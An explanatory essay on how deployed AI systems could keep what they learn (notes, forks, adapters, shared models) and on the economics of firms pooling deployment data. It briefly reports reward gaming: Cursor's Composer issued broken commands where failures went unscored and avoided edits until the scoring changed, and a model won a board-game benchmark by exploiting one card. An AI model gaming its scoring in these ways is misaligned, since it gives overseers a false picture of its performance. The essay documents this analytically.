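# Why businesses resist pooled learning from deployed AI, and the modular alternatives

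## How a deployed AI system could keep what it learns

Continual learning is the lasting improvement of an AI system from experience it gains after its release. Everyday business use produces such experience, as when an employee rewrites a letter the system drafted or a supervisor overrules a payment it recommended. The provider, the company that trains the model and rents it out, could collect these records from all its business customers and train one shared model on them. This pooling would in principle let each customer benefit from corrections made at all the others. Many businesses have reasons to refuse, and providers have reasons not to insist. The main alternative is to keep what the system learns at each business in a separate part that can be added to a model, removed or replaced.

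In a hypothetical example, two competing insurers rent the same claims-handling agent from one provider. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, opening files and filling in forms as well as writing text. The larger insurer has 10,000 settled claims on record and the smaller one has 2,000. The agent at the larger insurer recommends refusing a claim for a ruined ceiling because the policy excludes damage from slow leaks. A claims handler overrules it and the insurer pays, because the leak began in the flat upstairs and this insurer applies the exclusion only to pipes that the policyholder is responsible for. Where the correction goes determines whether the agent handles the next similar claim better, and at which insurer.

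### Weights, training and the session

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine what it does with any text it receives. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A program runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of these steps, the weights encode grammar, arithmetic and a fair amount of insurance law. Each example changes many weights, and each weight affects many answers, so this knowledge isn't stored as a list of separate entries. The trained model is the base model, from which all customers start.

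During use, the model also draws on its context, which is the text it has to work with in one session, such as its instructions, the policy wording, the claim documents and the conversation so far. Context can change the output a great deal without changing any weights. Dwarkesh Patel gave an example in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. When he wrote a piece with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and became useful once he had shown it his own rewrites, but all of that was lost when the session ended. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. If the claims handler types her reasoning into the session, the agent will probably get the rest of that claim right, but tomorrow's session will start without her reasoning and with the same weights as today's.

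Providers could in principle keep training a model while it is in use, but new training can erase what the model learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning* describes a 1989 experiment in which a small network learned addition facts involving the number one, then trained on facts involving two. The second round made it much worse at the first set. Mixing old examples in with the new ones reduces forgetting but also slows new learning.

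Fixed weights also protect the provider. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that malicious users could easily push a model into racism if it updated itself on every user's feedback. Providers also run their safety tests on a particular set of weights. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, whom Transformer cites, warned that those tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after release.

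### Four places to keep a correction

Deployment data are the inputs, actions, corrections and outcomes recorded while a system is in use. A trace is the record of one piece of work from request to outcome. The trace of the ceiling claim contains the claim form, the draft refusal, the handler's correction and the payment. Storing this trace will change how the agent acts only if something made from it is added to the agent's context or used to update its weights.

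| Where the learning sits | Who can use it | Who controls it | Can the customer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written notes outside the model | The customer, and anyone it gives a copy | Whoever runs the store of notes | Yes, one note at a time |
| Private fork: a full copy of the model with weights updated for one customer | That customer | The customer if it runs the copy itself, otherwise the provider under contract | The whole copy, yes; a single claim only by retraining |
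| Adapter or other module | The owner, and anyone the owner lets attach it | Whoever holds the module | The whole module at once; a single claim by retraining the module |
| Shared model | Every customer | The provider | Only if the provider retrains without the data |

Written notes are the simplest arrangement. After the claim closes, the agent writes down a short rule: when a slow leak began in a property the policyholder does not control, do not apply the exclusion. When the next claim arrives, it searches its saved rules and loads any that match into its context. The larger insurer's agent can use the lesson the same afternoon, and the handler can read, reword or delete it. The smaller insurer's agent has no access to the rule, so it keeps refusing claims for damaged ceilings.

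Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested nearly this set-up on simulated customer service at a bank. Their agent already had a searchable library of about 700 policy documents, and each of 97 tasks came up four times. With one model, Mistral Large, notes based only on a verdict of success or failure raised the success rate to 1.6 times the level without notes. When the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times that level, and the agent solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without notes. With corrections, the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. These gains are large for such a simple method, but much of the improvement may come from the agent meeting the same case again, which is easier than meeting a similar one. The three researchers also work for the company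 that makes the memory system they tested.

A system that relies on notes has to find the right ones at the right moment and fit them in the model's context. A private fork avoids both problems. The provider or the insurer copies the entire model and trains the copy on the insurer's own claims. The ceiling correction becomes one example among 10,000 and would barely change the weights on its own. The copy learns the pattern across many claims, including habits that no one at the company wrote down. The smaller insurer could also have a fork, trained on its own 2,000 claims.

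Forks are expensive to run. A provider saves money by processing many customers' requests together through one set of weights, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that separate weights for each user remove this saving. Control depends on who holds the copy. *Thomson* (2026) argues that institutions can take a model with publicly available weights and continue its training themselves, with modest resources and without catastrophic forgetting. An insurer that did so would own its fork outright. If the insurer rents a model and the fork stays on the provider's machines, it may lose everything the fork had learned when it leaves, which is a form of lock-in. A fork is also hard to correct, because it has no sentence to delete if the ceiling correction turns out to be wrong. Someone has to go back to a version saved before the training and repeat the training without that claim.

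An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained while the base model stays fixed. Transformer likens it to a sticky note in a cookbook with your own changes, and reports that Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers train adapters for its Gemini models. Training on the ceiling correction works much as it would for a fork, but the result is stored in a small separate file. Without that file, the base model is exactly what it was before. Removing the ceiling claim alone still requires retraining, but only of the adapter. The smaller insurer gains nothing unless the larger one lends or sells it the file, which a competitor may not want to do.

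A module is any separable part that holds learned knowledge. An adapter is one kind of module and, strictly speaking, a store of notes is another. The store of notes has its own row in the table because it acts through the context, where people can read it, while an adapter acts through numbers that people can't read.

With a shared model, the provider pools the ceiling correction with records from both insurers and every other customer, then trains the next version for everyone. The smaller insurer's agent may then pay for a ruined ceiling even though nobody there has ever corrected a decision about one. This could happen even if the smaller insurer had contributed no claims, in which case it would be free-riding. Paying might also be a mistake, because the handler's correction reflected how one company reads its own exclusion, and the smaller insurer may exclude every slow leak, wherever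 it began. A shared model has to learn which lessons apply to insurance in general and which apply to only one insurer, but the traces aren't labeled to show the difference.

Cursor, which makes an AI tool for writing software, runs such a loop in a commercial product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how it works for Cursor's coding model, Composer. The company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from users' sessions with the current version and converts the users' reactions into scores. It then adjusts all the model's weights to favor behavior that scored well, tests the new version and releases it. One round takes about five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but they could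 add up because the company can release several versions a day.

The same account shows how much the results depend on the provider's scoring. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model issued an invalid command. Because those attempts never counted against it, the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and Cursor had to change the rule. Programming also suits this loop unusually well because Jackson and colleagues usually have a user's reaction within an hour, whereas a disputed insurance claim can take months to settle.

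In a collective learning loop, a better shared model attracts more use, which supplies more experience to train on. Patel's essay suggests that an AI that could combine what all its copies learn might become superintelligent quite rapidly.

### How far continual learning had come by late 2026

Learning through notes improved sharply within 2026. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests models by having them play an obscure, card-based board game repeatedly while taking notes. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported no improvement across 30 playthroughs, with scores far below those of expert humans. In October, Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in over half its attempts, but it did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which the testers then banned. Most recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost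 as much as humans* reported that three models (Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Neon) got much better over ten playthroughs, which no earlier model had done. July's finding is therefore out of date, though playing a board game is very different from working in a claims department.

It is less clear what form the retained experience should take. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave models sequences of related problems in six fields and compared each system with the same system starting fresh every time. It measured the gain as a share of the fresh system's remaining room for improvement. The best result was 25.4%, from a model that kept its whole history in context. The same model with a notepad that it edited itself gained 18.2%. Among the systems built on another model, GPT-5.4, one dedicated memory product tied with plain history, and a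 second did far worse at more than three times the cost. Systems commonly failed by relying on outdated conclusions. When the testers changed the structure of an unfamiliar database halfway through a task, systems kept using what they had concluded before the change. An insurer that rewrites its policy terms every January would have the same problem. Newer models have replaced all those tested, so the percentages probably understate what is now possible. The comparison also left out every method that changes a model's weights.

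In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues tested one small model on 109 tasks in four settings: repairing a code library, organizing files, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and fixing database queries. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones.

| What the model kept | Average success |
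|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| An adapter, trained on its own attempts | 37.0% |
| Past attempts, kept in context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Most of the gain came from context. The last step, training, raised the result from 49.4% to 51.6%. That increase is not much larger than the statistical error on the two figures, though the same kind of training also raised the average under each of the three other ways of choosing which attempts to keep. A second training method, used alone, left the model slightly worse than no learning at all (27.1%).

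Experience in context had the side effect of making the model submit answers on the database tasks more and more often without first running a query to check them. Adding the trained adapter restored much of the checking.

These sequences were short, between 21 and 44 tasks. On the longest, the adapter alone did about as well as the best use of context. The larger insurer's ten thousand claims would come to ten million tokens even at a thousand tokens each. Transformer put the largest context windows at one to two million tokens at the start of 2026, so the insurer's agent could not fit its whole record in context. It would have to look up a few claims at a time, work from condensed notes, or have the record trained into weights, in which case someone would have to decide whose weights they are.

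## The case that pooled experience would speed up AI

Dwarkesh Patel makes the boldest case for a collective learning loop in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Human employees, he argues, are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practice. The models of 2025 had no lasting way of doing this. If AI progress had stopped there, Patel guessed, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have gone away. He then considered what would follow once models could learn on the job:

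1. Copies of one model take up different jobs across the economy.
2. Each copy gets better at its own job through practice, as a new employee would.
3. The provider merges what all the copies have learned into one model, which people cannot do with their own experience.
4. The merged model knows how to do every job that any copy has held, and it goes back out to all of them.

Patel calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion." In the usual account of an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. Patel's version does not require better algorithms, because the systems improve through experience on the job.

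The case depends on merging what separate agents learn. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, passes on a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that specialized agents might do their jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model. That model would learn from all of them in batches through distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of another.

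*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* applies distillation to everyday feedback. When a user objects to an answer, the same model can often use the objection to improve it. The method identifies which words the model would have been more likely to produce had it already seen the objection, then trains it to make those words more likely in its first answer. In the case of the ruined ceiling, the model could be trained on the claims handler's objection without anyone scoring the refusal letter.

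Merging could still be slow or require a lot of computation. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations. Greenblatt expected AI companies to soon use 10²⁷ on a single training run, equivalent to more than 3,000 lifetimes. A model that learned as much from each example as a person does, with similar computation, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt expected automated AI research to arrive before such a model, and inferred that until then AI would need either more examples than people do or more computation for each one.

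### Nadella's reply

In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* (November 2025), Patel put the argument to Microsoft's chief executive. Nadella accepted the conclusion, saying that if one model were the most widely deployed in the world, saw all the data and learned continuously, "that's game set match and you shut shop."

He didn't expect any model to get into that position. Several models already shared the market for AI coding tools, and he thought the dominance of any one was shrinking every day. He compared models to databases, where different types survive because they suit different uses. Continual learning would give some advantage to whoever had the most data, which he called "data liquidity," but he doubted that this would happen in every field, region and customer segment at once.

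Nadella has a stake in being right, because a single winner would badly damage Microsoft's business of renting out computing power for many companies' models and swapping one model for another in its own products. But there was some support for his view at the time. According to figures Patel cited in the interview, three rival coding tools (GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor) each had revenue of around a billion dollars.

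Smaller learning loops could still form in a market too divided for one loop to cover the whole economy. A provider that handled most of the world's insurance claims could pull ahead in claims handling without experience in any other industry. It might not be the company that built the best general model. Nadella suggested that a company with plenty of data could take a freely available model and train it further, leaving the original developer with a "winner's curse." The size of such a company's lead would depend on how quickly errors fall as data accumulate.

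### What data from 100 firms would add

A learning curve describes that relationship. A common form is

E(n) = E₀ + A × n^(−β)

where E is the error rate and n is the amount of data. E₀ is the error that no amount of data removes, such as the claims paid on forgeries good enough to fool anyone. The rest is avoidable error. A is the avoidable error after a single example, and β (beta) sets how fast it shrinks.

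If 100 firms of equal size pool their data, n becomes 100 times larger, and the avoidable error falls by a factor of 100^β. The size of the benefit depends heavily on β:

| β | Fall in avoidable error with 100 firms | An avoidable error of 10% becomes | Equal firms needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 1.0% | 4 |
| 0.3 | 4-fold | 2.5% | about 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.6-fold | 6.3% | about 1,000 |

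These values of β are only illustrations. At 0.5, errors shrink as fast as the error in an average of independent measurements does when more measurements are added. At 0.1, a provider would need about a thousand firms to reduce errors as much as four firms would at 0.5. There seems to be no public estimate of β for records of business use. In December 2025 Patel guessed that learning from deployment would follow a curve of this kind, with the number of deployed copies in place of n.

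Even a small drop in the error rate per step can matter a lot in long tasks. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to settle a claim and gets 1% of steps wrong, and any mistake ruins the claim. It will settle about 37% of claims correctly. If pooling cuts the error rate per step by a factor of 1.6, that share rises to about 53%, and with a tenfold cut it reaches about 90%. Real agents can often notice and repair their mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller.

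### Overlap and rare cases

The calculation assumes that another firm's data are worth as much as a firm's own, which often won't be true. Patel's December essay describes a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at dinner with the biologist said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so someone would need a new training set-up for every laboratory and every small task. He thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs consists of skills specific to one company.

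This complicates his own argument. An agent gains more from learning at work when the job depends on local knowledge, but less of what it learns is then useful to other firms. If only a tenth of what the other 99 firms record is relevant, the pool gives each member the equivalent of about 11 firms' data, not 100. The avoidable error then falls 3.3-fold when β is 0.5, and 1.3-fold when it is 0.1.

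Pooling also helps less when firms' cases are too similar. If all 100 insurers mostly settle the same simple burst-pipe claims, the hundredth insurer's records add little to those of the first few. Pooling should help most where firms do the same kind of work but meet different cases.

The benefit of pooling is clearest for rare cases. Suppose one kind of insurance claim turns up once in 100,000 claims. An insurer with 10,000 claims on record has less than a 10% chance of having seen one, while 100 such insurers would together have about ten. These claims barely affect the average error rate, so whether they justify a pool depends on how serious a mistake would be. In a robotaxi, a mistake in a rare situation can kill someone. A robotaxi fleet's operator can also pool the records of all its cars without anyone else's permission, because it owns them.

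Patel doubted in December that most office jobs have enough rare cases to keep the loop going. He wrote that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he wondered whether the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. A reader replying on the Dwarkesh Podcast site agreed about consulting but said that in AI research or physical work, even the billionth copy might meet something new. The same reader argued that automating all of a job is worth far more than automating 90% to 99% of it. If so, the last rare cases could be valuable despite being few.

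By then Patel had also given up the idea that the first company to solve continual learning would dominate the market. He expected progress to come in stages, with one laboratory releasing a partial solution and competitors working out how it was done, then soon copying and improving it. Earlier feedback loops, such as more chatbot users supposedly leading to a better chatbot, had done little to reduce competition between the leading companies. He suspected that staff moving between companies, rumors or reverse engineering kept any one company from staying ahead. The reader's explanation was that most progress so far had come from data and computing power that every leading company could get. Data from customers' workplaces would be different if only one provider had them.

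### What training on live use has delivered

Cursor, the maker of coding tools whose Composer model retrains on users' reactions, has published the most detailed results. An earlier product, Tab, guesses a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. By September 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor turned the responses into training, using a simplified version of the scoring. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for making a suggestion is

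0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. As it later did with Composer, Cursor released each new version quickly to collect fresh reactions, because the method only works on data from the version it is training. Each round took between one and a half and two hours.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of typing, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected far fewer. This is a real improvement for anyone who dislikes interruptions, but it seems to come more from the model learning when to show nothing than from learning to program better.

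Composer's gains, published in March 2026, were similarly modest, though its responses also came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues explain that the signal from live use is noisy, so each round needs a lot of data to improve the model at all. That favors a provider with many customers. They also report that live training led Composer to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor changed the scoring. In a pooled system, a fault like this reaches every customer with the next release.

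Neither account compares a model trained on many customers' data with one trained on a single customer's. The gains show that live use helps, but not how much pooling contributes. To estimate β, Cursor could train otherwise identical versions on data from 10, 100 and 1,000 customers and compare them. It is instead exploring ways to tailor Composer to organizations whose code differs from the general pattern, which suggests that one shared model doesn't suit everyone.

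Cursor's data have since gone into a much larger model. Cursor (2026) dates its partnership with SpaceX's AI unit to April 2026 and the completed takeover to August, and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build in November. The partnership's first general model, Grok 4.5, came out in July. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the training included trillions of tokens recording how programmers and agents work with code, but doesn't report how much these data contributed. Cursor's own coding benchmark can't be used to estimate the contribution, because part of the company's code was accidentally included in the training data and gave the model an advantage of unknown size. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that SpaceX's AI unit didn't claim to beat its competitors' largest and latest models.

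A later model in the series was still behind on programming. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* compares it with Anthropic's Fable 5.1:

| Test | Grok 4.7 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (software engineering) | 46.3% | 51.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (multi-hour terminal work) | 37.6% | 57.9% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0% | 56.4% |
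| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark (legal work) | 19.6% | 6.7% |

Grok's clear leads are in law and electrical engineering, where a code editor presumably collects little experience. So a huge record of programmers' work has not produced a runaway lead in programming, which fits Patel's later view. This is weak evidence about pooling, because Anthropic also has a popular coding tool and the two companies differ in many other ways. The data may also have helped SpaceX's AI unit catch up. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports that Elon Musk told Cursor's staff in August that the unit had fallen behind its competitors.

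### Whether AI needs the pool

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, responded to Patel's June essay by denying that continual learning is an obstacle to progress. He called it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem." He argued that people had not yet given models the relevant record of their work and that the tools for collecting it were poor. An AI model estimated that everything he had published in the newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens, few enough to fit in some models' context at the time. He expected larger models, better search and more context to produce something indistinguishable from learning on the job. He thought models would handle context better in 2026 and perhaps adapt rapidly in 2027.

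The 2026 experiments mostly support Lambert on this point. Keeping notes and past attempts in context has produced larger gains than updating the weights, at least over short sequences of tasks. If that continues, a business could get an agent that adapts to how it works without letting the provider train on its data. But Lambert's argument is about how one system adapts to one user. A correction stored in the larger insurer's context still doesn't help the smaller insurer, so richer context replaces the second step of Patel's argument but not the third.

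Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks experience from deployment is indispensable. For most jobs, he argues, the available text is description, commentary and advice, with no record of the steps someone took to do the work. Programming is an exception because the code is itself the work. He compares the usual training to teaching a chess program from commentary without any games. A more efficient learner wouldn't help where the relevant data don't exist, and some can't exist in advance, because nobody knows what a market will want until people start buying. AI companies would therefore have to put their models to work across the economy and persuade customers to share what happened.

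Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects a shortage of such data to matter for a shorter time. Its *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) separates the need for more of the same kind of data (quantity) from the need for better demonstrations (quality) and for data on skills that are missing altogether (coverage), and examines where each shortage would slow AI down.

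Forethought thinks missing data could delay the automation of AI research, which may require records of many different research tasks. AI companies do this research themselves, so they can study every failure without a customer's permission. Once AI can do the research, Forethought expects rapid progress inside the companies' data centers. Missing data becomes a problem again when the resulting systems have to learn everyone else's jobs, but Forethought expects that by then they will need no more examples than people do. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each occupation.

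That would change how much pooling helps. Suppose 100 insurers have 10,000 claims each, and an agent's avoidable error is 50% after one claim. A slow learner, with β at 0.1, would reach 20% error on one insurer's claims and 13% on all of them. A fast learner, with β at 0.5, would reach 0.5% on one insurer's claims and 0.05% on all of them. Pooling cuts the fast learner's error tenfold, but that is less than half a percentage point, and many insurers would probably accept the result they could get alone. Better learning algorithms could therefore make pooling less necessary even as they increase its proportional effect.

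Reed and Forethought disagree mainly about whether researchers can develop such a learner without wide deployment. Forethought points out that methods of learning carry over between fields much better than trained models do. For example, one learning method produced models that mastered chess and Go, although a model trained on chess is no good at Go. Reed doubts that an isolated laboratory could tell a good method from a bad one without varied real problems to test it on. Forethought proposes developing a method on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones, along with a few real jobs. This seems promising for office work that a few thousand volunteers could demonstrate, but it is less convincing for knowledge that comes only from dealing with actual customers and competitors.

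In both accounts, providers still need some access to real work, and Forethought's larger uncertainty is whether businesses will refuse it. A company's data may be what sets it apart, and AI trained on that data could end up serving its competitors. Businesses also fear that their data will reach people who shouldn't have it. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes one such scare at a provider in 2026.

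Forethought expects payment to overcome some of this resistance, because a provider could use a company's data across the whole economy and so pay more for it than the company would earn from the data on its own. It is more confident in exclusive deals, in which the provider trains a model on one company's data and the model works only for that company. It concedes that such models would learn more slowly than one trained on many firms' data.

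## When shared data helps rivals more than it helps the firm

If two competitors pool their records, both get better models. In the running example, the larger insurer would avoid a few more mistakes by learning from the smaller one's 2,000 claims, while the smaller insurer would avoid many more by learning from the larger one's 10,000 and could use the savings to win customers. The larger insurer therefore has to weigh the gain from its own improvement against the loss from its rival's.

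### Two firms choosing how much to sell

*Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) works out this comparison for two firms whose data lower the cost of what they sell. Its example is taxi companies that use trip records to schedule drivers. Each firm decides how much to sell, and prices then settle at the level where buyers take all of it (Cournot competition). For the insurers, the quantity is the number of policies, and better claims handling lowers the cost of each policy by reducing wrong payments.

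The price that firm 1 can charge is

p₁ = 1 − q₁ − γq₂

where q₁ and q₂ are the quantities that the two firms sell. A price of 1 is high enough to drive away every buyer. The symbol γ (gamma) measures how similar the products are. When γ is 0, the rival's sales have no effect on firm 1's price. When γ is close to 1, buyers barely distinguish the two products, and each policy the rival sells lowers firm 1's price almost as much as one of its own would.

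Each firm's cost per unit follows the same kind of learning curve as the error rate in the previous section:

c(n) = c₀ + k × n^(−β)

Here c₀ is the cost with a perfect model and k sets the size of the avoidable cost, while n and β have the same meaning as before. The condition for sharing follows in four steps:

1. Firm 1's profit is its margin times its sales, (1 − q₁ − γq₂ − c₁) × q₁. For any given q₂, this is highest when q₁ = (1 − c₁ − γq₂)/2.
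2. Firm 2 makes the same calculation. Solving the two equations together gives q₁ = (2 − γ − 2c₁ + γc₂)/(4 − γ²).
3. At that quantity, firm 1's margin equals q₁, so its profit is q₁². Sharing therefore pays for firm 1 exactly when it raises q₁.
4. Suppose sharing cuts firm 1's cost by s₁ and firm 2's by s₂. Then q₁ rises only if 2s₁ is greater than γs₂.

So firm 1 gains only if its own saving is more than γ/2 times its rival's. If the firms start with n₁ and n₂ records, the condition is

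n₁^(−β) − (n₁ + n₂)^(−β) > (γ/2) × [n₂^(−β) − (n₁ + n₂)^(−β)]

which is Tsoy and Konstantinov's condition with the terms rearranged. Both c₀ and k have dropped out. Firm 2 faces the same test with n₁ and n₂ swapped, and the deal needs both firms to agree.

If γ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each insurer needs a saving of more than 40% of its rival's. The table shows what happens to profits when c₀ is 0.5 and k is 10.

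| Records held | Cost per policy before sharing | Cost after sharing | Larger insurer's profit | Smaller insurer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 2,000 | 0.600 and 0.724 | 0.591 for both | −28% | +344% |
| 10,000 and 9,000 | 0.600 and 0.605 | 0.573 for both | +12% | +20% |

When the smaller insurer has 2,000 records, the larger one saves 0.009 per policy and the smaller one saves 0.132. The larger insurer refuses because its saving is 7% of its rival's, although the smaller one would accept. When the smaller insurer has 9,000 records, the larger one saves 0.027 and the smaller one saves 0.033, and both accept. Two insurers with equal records would always accept, because they would save the same amount and γ/2 is less than 1.

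An insurer with 10,000 records would accept sharing once its rival had about 5,800. If γ were 0.4, about 3,900 would be enough. If the insurers competed by setting prices, which usually makes competition fiercer, the rival would need about 7,300. The learning curve matters less in this example. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that harder tasks, which have a lower β, favor sharing. But lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 only reduces the rival's minimum from about 5,800 records to about 5,400.

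The larger insurer would accept a rival with just 2,000 records only if γ were below about 0.13, which means the two would have to sell almost unrelated products. But the calculation assumes that every record is equally useful to both firms, and a home insurer would learn little from a pet insurer's claims. The firms with the most useful records often sell the most similar products, so helping them also carries the most competitive risk.

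The insurers could agree to trade only part of their data. Tsoy and Konstantinov model this as a standard bargaining problem, in which the two sides settle on the deal that maximizes the product of their gains. When the savings are small compared with profit margins, the smaller insurer hands over all 2,000 of its records under their formula, and the larger one hands over about 250, or 2.5% of its own. Both gain, but the larger insurer's agent learns from 12,000 claims and the smaller one's from 2,250. If the smaller insurer had 9,000 records, it would get all of the larger one's data in return.

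Bargaining is more complicated with three or four firms, because each has to consider which groups the others might form. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's simulations, the groups that agreed to share data became smaller as products became more similar and as the learning task became easier, which fits the two-firm result. Tsoy and Konstantinov leave out legal limits and training costs, and they assume that firms know how much data their competitors hold.

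### Fleets that learn by working

The insurers' records already exist, but in many industries a firm has to deploy more machines to get more data, so sharing affects how many it buys. Tong and Manea (2026), in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, study this with robots as their main example. In their model, two identical firms buy machines in an early period, and the data from those machines make all machines more productive later. A firm's later productivity depends only on its own early fleet in the separate regime, and on both firms' early fleets together in the pooled regime.

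In the first case, the price stays the same however much the firms produce. Neither firm can then hurt the other by producing more, and pooling always raises their combined profit. Even so, both buy too few machines early on. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and would bring the firm that buys it $90,000, including the value of its data to that firm, while the same data would be worth $20,000 to the other firm. Buying the robot would make the two firms $10,000 better off together, but the buyer would lose $10,000, so it doesn't buy the robot.

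Pooling data can increase or reduce early purchases of machines compared with keeping data separate. If the learning curve is still steep when the data double, pooling makes machines more productive and each firm wants more of them. If the curve has flattened by then, the rival's data already provide most of the improvement, so a firm has less reason to buy machines for the data they would produce.

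Tong and Manea then let the price fall as output rises:

P = a − bQ

Q is the total output of both firms, a is the price when output is close to zero, and b is how much the price drops for each extra unit. Before buying any machines, each firm announces whether it will share, and the pool forms only if both agree. In the simplest case, each firm has a fixed fleet of K machines that it can't expand. Let η (eta) be output per machine in the later period, with the value η_s if the firms keep their data separate and η_p if they pool. Each firm produces Kη, the price is a − 2bKη, and the firm's revenue is the product of the two. Subtracting revenue under separate learning from revenue under pooling gives

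gain from pooling = K(η_p − η_s) × [a − 2bK(η_p + η_s)]

Pooling makes machines more productive, so the part before the bracket is positive. Both firms therefore gain only if the bracket is positive too, which means that b must be below the threshold

b* = a / [2K(η_p + η_s)]

If a = 10 and K = 1, and productivity is 1 for separate firms and 1.5 for pooled ones, the threshold is 10/(2 × 2.5) = 2.

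| b | Price if separate | Profit per firm if separate | Price if pooled | Profit per firm if pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 2.1 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 5.55 |

These profits leave out the cost of the machines, which is the same with or without pooling. At b = 1, pooling raises each firm's output by half and lowers the price only from 8 to 7, so both firms gain. At b = 2.1, the price falls so far that each firm earns less from selling 1.5 units than it did from selling 1.

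The result doesn't depend on this particular demand curve. Two identical firms with fixed fleets split the industry's revenue equally and have the same costs with or without the pool, so they will keep pooling only if the extra output raises the industry's total revenue. That happens when demand is elastic, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by more than 1%.

Tong and Manea point out that demand for necessities is usually inelastic, and they conclude that forcing firms to share data is least likely to be beneficial in those markets. This seems right for the firms but not for their customers. At b = 2.1, buyers get three units at 3.7 each when the firms pool their data and two units at 5.8 each when they don't. Pooling increases the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay, the usual measure of their benefit, by 5.25, while the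 two firms together lose 0.5. A rule requiring pooling could be worth having even though both firms would oppose it. Tong and Manea leave open whether pooling raises total welfare once firms compete.

The formula also depends on narrow assumptions. In this example, it holds only while b is below about 2.22. Above that, each firm would earn more by leaving some machines idle, but Tong and Manea assume that every machine runs at full capacity. Higher productivity therefore always raises output, and firms can't use it to produce the same amount with fewer machines. This helps explain why two equal firms can lose by pooling here but always gain when data lower their costs and they can choose how much to sell. A robotaxi company that can suddenly carry more passengers with the same cars may resemble Tong and Manea's firms. Claims handling seems closer to the case where data lower costs, since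 a better agent settles the same claims with fewer mistakes.

When Tong and Manea let the firms choose and expand their fleets, they had to solve the equations numerically. The results still depended on demand. Where buyers readily absorbed extra output, pooling stayed profitable and became slightly more so as the number of firms grew. In a market close to saturation, competition gradually wore away the gain. Where extra output mainly pushed down the price, pooling was unprofitable throughout.

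### A contract with equal gains

*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) argues that rivals can share data if they choose the right amounts. It considers firms that compete on the quality of their predictions, as hotel-booking sites do when they guess which hotels a visitor will like. A firm's accuracy is the chance that a visitor accepts what the site offers, and it depends on the number of records used to train the firm's model. The firm's market share is its accuracy raised to a power r, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all firms, where r sets how strongly customers react to differences in accuracy. Its profit is market share times accuracy.

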